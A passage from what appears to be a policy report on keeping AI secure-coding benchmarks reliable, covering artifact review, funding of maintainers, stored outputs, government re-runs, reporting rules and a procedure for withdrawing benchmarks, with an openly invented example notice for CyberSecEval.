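In artifact review, volunteers check the code and data that accompany a paper. Chu and colleagues needed more than 220 hours to try each benchmark repository twice, or about four hours per attempt. They recommend that authors specify exact software versions, provide a short working example and consider using containers. Only one of the benchmarks they tested came with a container.

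Siddiq and colleagues found that existing badges are a weak guarantee. Even a thorough review goes out of date when a package changes the following month. Reviewers could address both problems by requiring an automatic self-test that rebuilds the container every month, runs the reference solutions and alerts the maintainer to any wrong verdict. This would catch many broken environments with little effort, though it wouldn't reveal gaps in the attacks.

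### Paid maintainers

A paid maintainer has time for work that doesn't lead to a paper. Inspect Evals is the best evidence that paying maintainers works, because its staff have corrected scoring faults in benchmarks they didn't create. Governments and charities have funded most of this work so far. AI companies could also contribute, for example by paying a common fund an annual fee for each public benchmark in their system cards.

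Company money would create a conflict of interest, since a maintainer might hesitate to make a correction that lowers a funder's score. The fund could reduce this risk by paying for several years in advance and letting a separate board choose the repairs. A fee per benchmark could also discourage companies from reporting results on public benchmarks, but a contribution based on company size would avoid that.

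### Stored outputs and logs

If researchers keep every program a model writes, others can re-score the programs after the benchmark is corrected. The larger CWEval study was able to include two withdrawn Gemini models because their results had been stored. The 380,800 programs in that study would fit in less than one gigabyte, assuming two kilobytes each, and researchers could put them in a free public archive.

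Logs from attack agents are more dangerous to publish, because they can contain working exploits as well as answers that later models might learn. A similar risk exists in jailbreak research, where Chu and colleagues found 940 successful jailbreak responses in one benchmark's public files, with no warning or access control. An archive could publish the verdict for each task and give the full logs only to approved researchers. This would slow outside checks but keep the evidence available after the model is gone.

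### Scheduled re-runs by government institutes

A government institute could run a fixed list of benchmarks on new models every three months. Each round should include one open-weight model from the previous round. If that unchanged model's score moved by more than chance would explain, the institute would know that something in the test had changed.

Model fees for secure-coding tests would be low, since the larger CWEval re-run had a budget of only 600 dollars for eight proprietary models. Taxpayers would mainly pay for staff, and for isolated test environments if the list included attack tests.

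The institutes already do part of this work. CAISI, the American institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A March presentation by NIST (2026) includes the task to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" AI evaluations related to national security. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2. But these are evaluations of particular models, not a regular series on a fixed set of public benchmarks.

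NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. This limits contamination, but according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will begin with models that process images and text.

Governments may concentrate on their own security priorities and neglect everyday code. CAISI's presentation lists national security tests and "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models among its main activities. But governments also buy AI systems, and CAISI has agreed to support evaluations during federal procurement. An agency that plans to use a coding assistant has a direct interest in whether the assistant writes secure code.

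### Reporting duties in guidance and law

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft of its recommended practices for automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Public comment closed on 31 March. Adoption is voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also notes, so developers don't have to report their tests, even though the draft explains how to.

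In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published joint guidance on running automated evaluations. The guidance does not cover how to build them. It also excludes tests of agents because the agent software and the isolated environment raise further questions, so it applies more directly to a test like CWEval than to one like CVE-Bench.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to assess cyber offence among other risks. This gives signatories a reason to run attack tests, but not necessarily to check whether ordinary generated code is secure.

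A law could require companies to publish at least one secure-coding result for each model, along with the benchmark version, the settings and the number of security tests they ran. The companies would pay for the tests, and a regulator would pay for enforcement. The main dangers are that companies would train for whichever benchmark the law named, and that the law would keep requiring it long after it was outdated. Lawmakers could instead accept any maintained benchmark that tests both functionality and security, but someone would then have to decide when a benchmark no longer qualified.

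### When and how to withdraw a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding whether to deprecate a benchmark, meaning that people should stop using it to evaluate current and future models. The table lists their seven criteria with examples from code security, some of which are invented.

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading systems score above 90% on CyberGym's standard setting |
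| Contamination | A model has learned a benchmark's secure reference solutions |
| Statistical bias | Nearly all programs in a vulnerability-detection test are safe, so always answering "safe" earns a high score |
| High annotation error rate | Many task descriptions concern a different fault from the one the test checks |
| Task obsolescence | The tasks concern a programming library that developers no longer use |
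| Invalidated assumptions | The test assumes short answers, but newer models need room to reason |
| Semantic drift | MITRE changes the definition of a weakness, but the benchmark keeps the old labels |

The framework doesn't set thresholds, such as a maximum error rate. Its creators compare the criteria to case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. This flexibility suits benchmarks with very different faults, but two institutions could reach opposite decisions about the same benchmark.

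A partial withdrawal removes or repairs the faulty tasks and keeps the rest. This is usually enough for leaked data, unbalanced tasks or a limited number of wrong labels. A full withdrawal is more appropriate if the task no longer matters or the whole design depends on a false assumption.

The process has three stages. First, the benchmark's developers or an outside body regularly assess it, using scores, published criticism and user complaints. They then write a report, and finally they notify users through the channels where the benchmark was announced. They should also contact important users directly, since those users may otherwise keep using an uncorrected version, as OpenAI did with CVE-Bench.

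The report, or notice, should contain:

- who issued it and how to contact them
- the benchmark's name, version and developers
- the parts it affects
- the reasons and evidence
- the timetable
- any corrected version or alternative
- how to interpret old results
- which uses remain permitted, such as research on the benchmark itself
- how to appeal, if an outside body issued it

San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting outside bodies withdraw benchmarks, because some benchmarks have no active developers. The EU's AI Office would keep a list of withdrawn safety benchmarks and require companies to update their system cards after a withdrawal notice. A benchmark's developers could appeal to independent experts and offer to repair it.

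One proposal is to block access to models tested on withdrawn benchmarks, to speed up the retirement of bad tests. If reporting is optional, however, a company could avoid the penalty by publishing no results. Requiring companies to label such scores as outdated would be less likely to discourage reporting.

Replacement benchmarks don't always last either. A sample notice in the 2025 paper withdraws the original SWE-bench as of November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified three months after that fictional date. A notice should therefore include a date for reviewing the replacement it recommends.

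### A hypothetical notice for CyberSecEval

The insecure-code tests in CyberSecEval are a good example because they have documented faults but belong to a larger suite. The criticisms in the notice below are real, but the notice itself is invented, including its issuer, dates and deadlines.

The notice withdraws the two pass rates completely, which counts as a partial withdrawal of the suite. It does so because the rates relied on a false assumption, that a scanner can judge the security of code without anyone checking whether the code works. Low scores and a few bad prompts are less serious problems and would not justify withdrawing these tests.

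| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | A national AI institute, with a named contact |
| Benchmark and developer | CyberSecEval 4, Meta |
| Affected parts | Pass rates from the instruct and autocomplete tests |
| Unaffected parts | Tests of prompt injection, malware analysis and other risks |
| Reasons | An empty function can pass. Some prompts ask for code that the detector always rejects. The detector changed without a separate version number. |
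| Evidence | The published criticism by Peng and colleagues, and a new check of 200 answers by two independent reviewers |
| Timetable | Announcement on 1 March 2027, withdrawal on 1 September 2027, review of this notice one year later |
| Alternative | CWEval, for working and secure code. It covers five programming languages, compared with CyberSecEval's eight. |
| Old results | Don't compare scores from different detectors. Groups that kept their answers can scan them again with one fixed detector, but should not present the result as a rate of working, secure code. |
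| Permitted uses | Research on the benchmark, and re-runs that connect old scores to a corrected version |
| Appeal | Meta or any user can appeal by 1 June 2027. Independent experts reply within 60 days. |

Meta could reply that it has already removed invalid prompts and replaced the old detector. The experts would then run the current version on the reference samples and check whether the listed faults remain. If Meta also added functional tests and gave the detector its own version number, the institute could change the notice to recommend the corrected version.

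The institute would have to pay for the new check, which could take much more time than writing the notice. If two people each reviewed all 200 answers at 15 minutes per answer, they would need 100 hours in total. They could then publish their labels so that Meta or another group could test the next detector against them.
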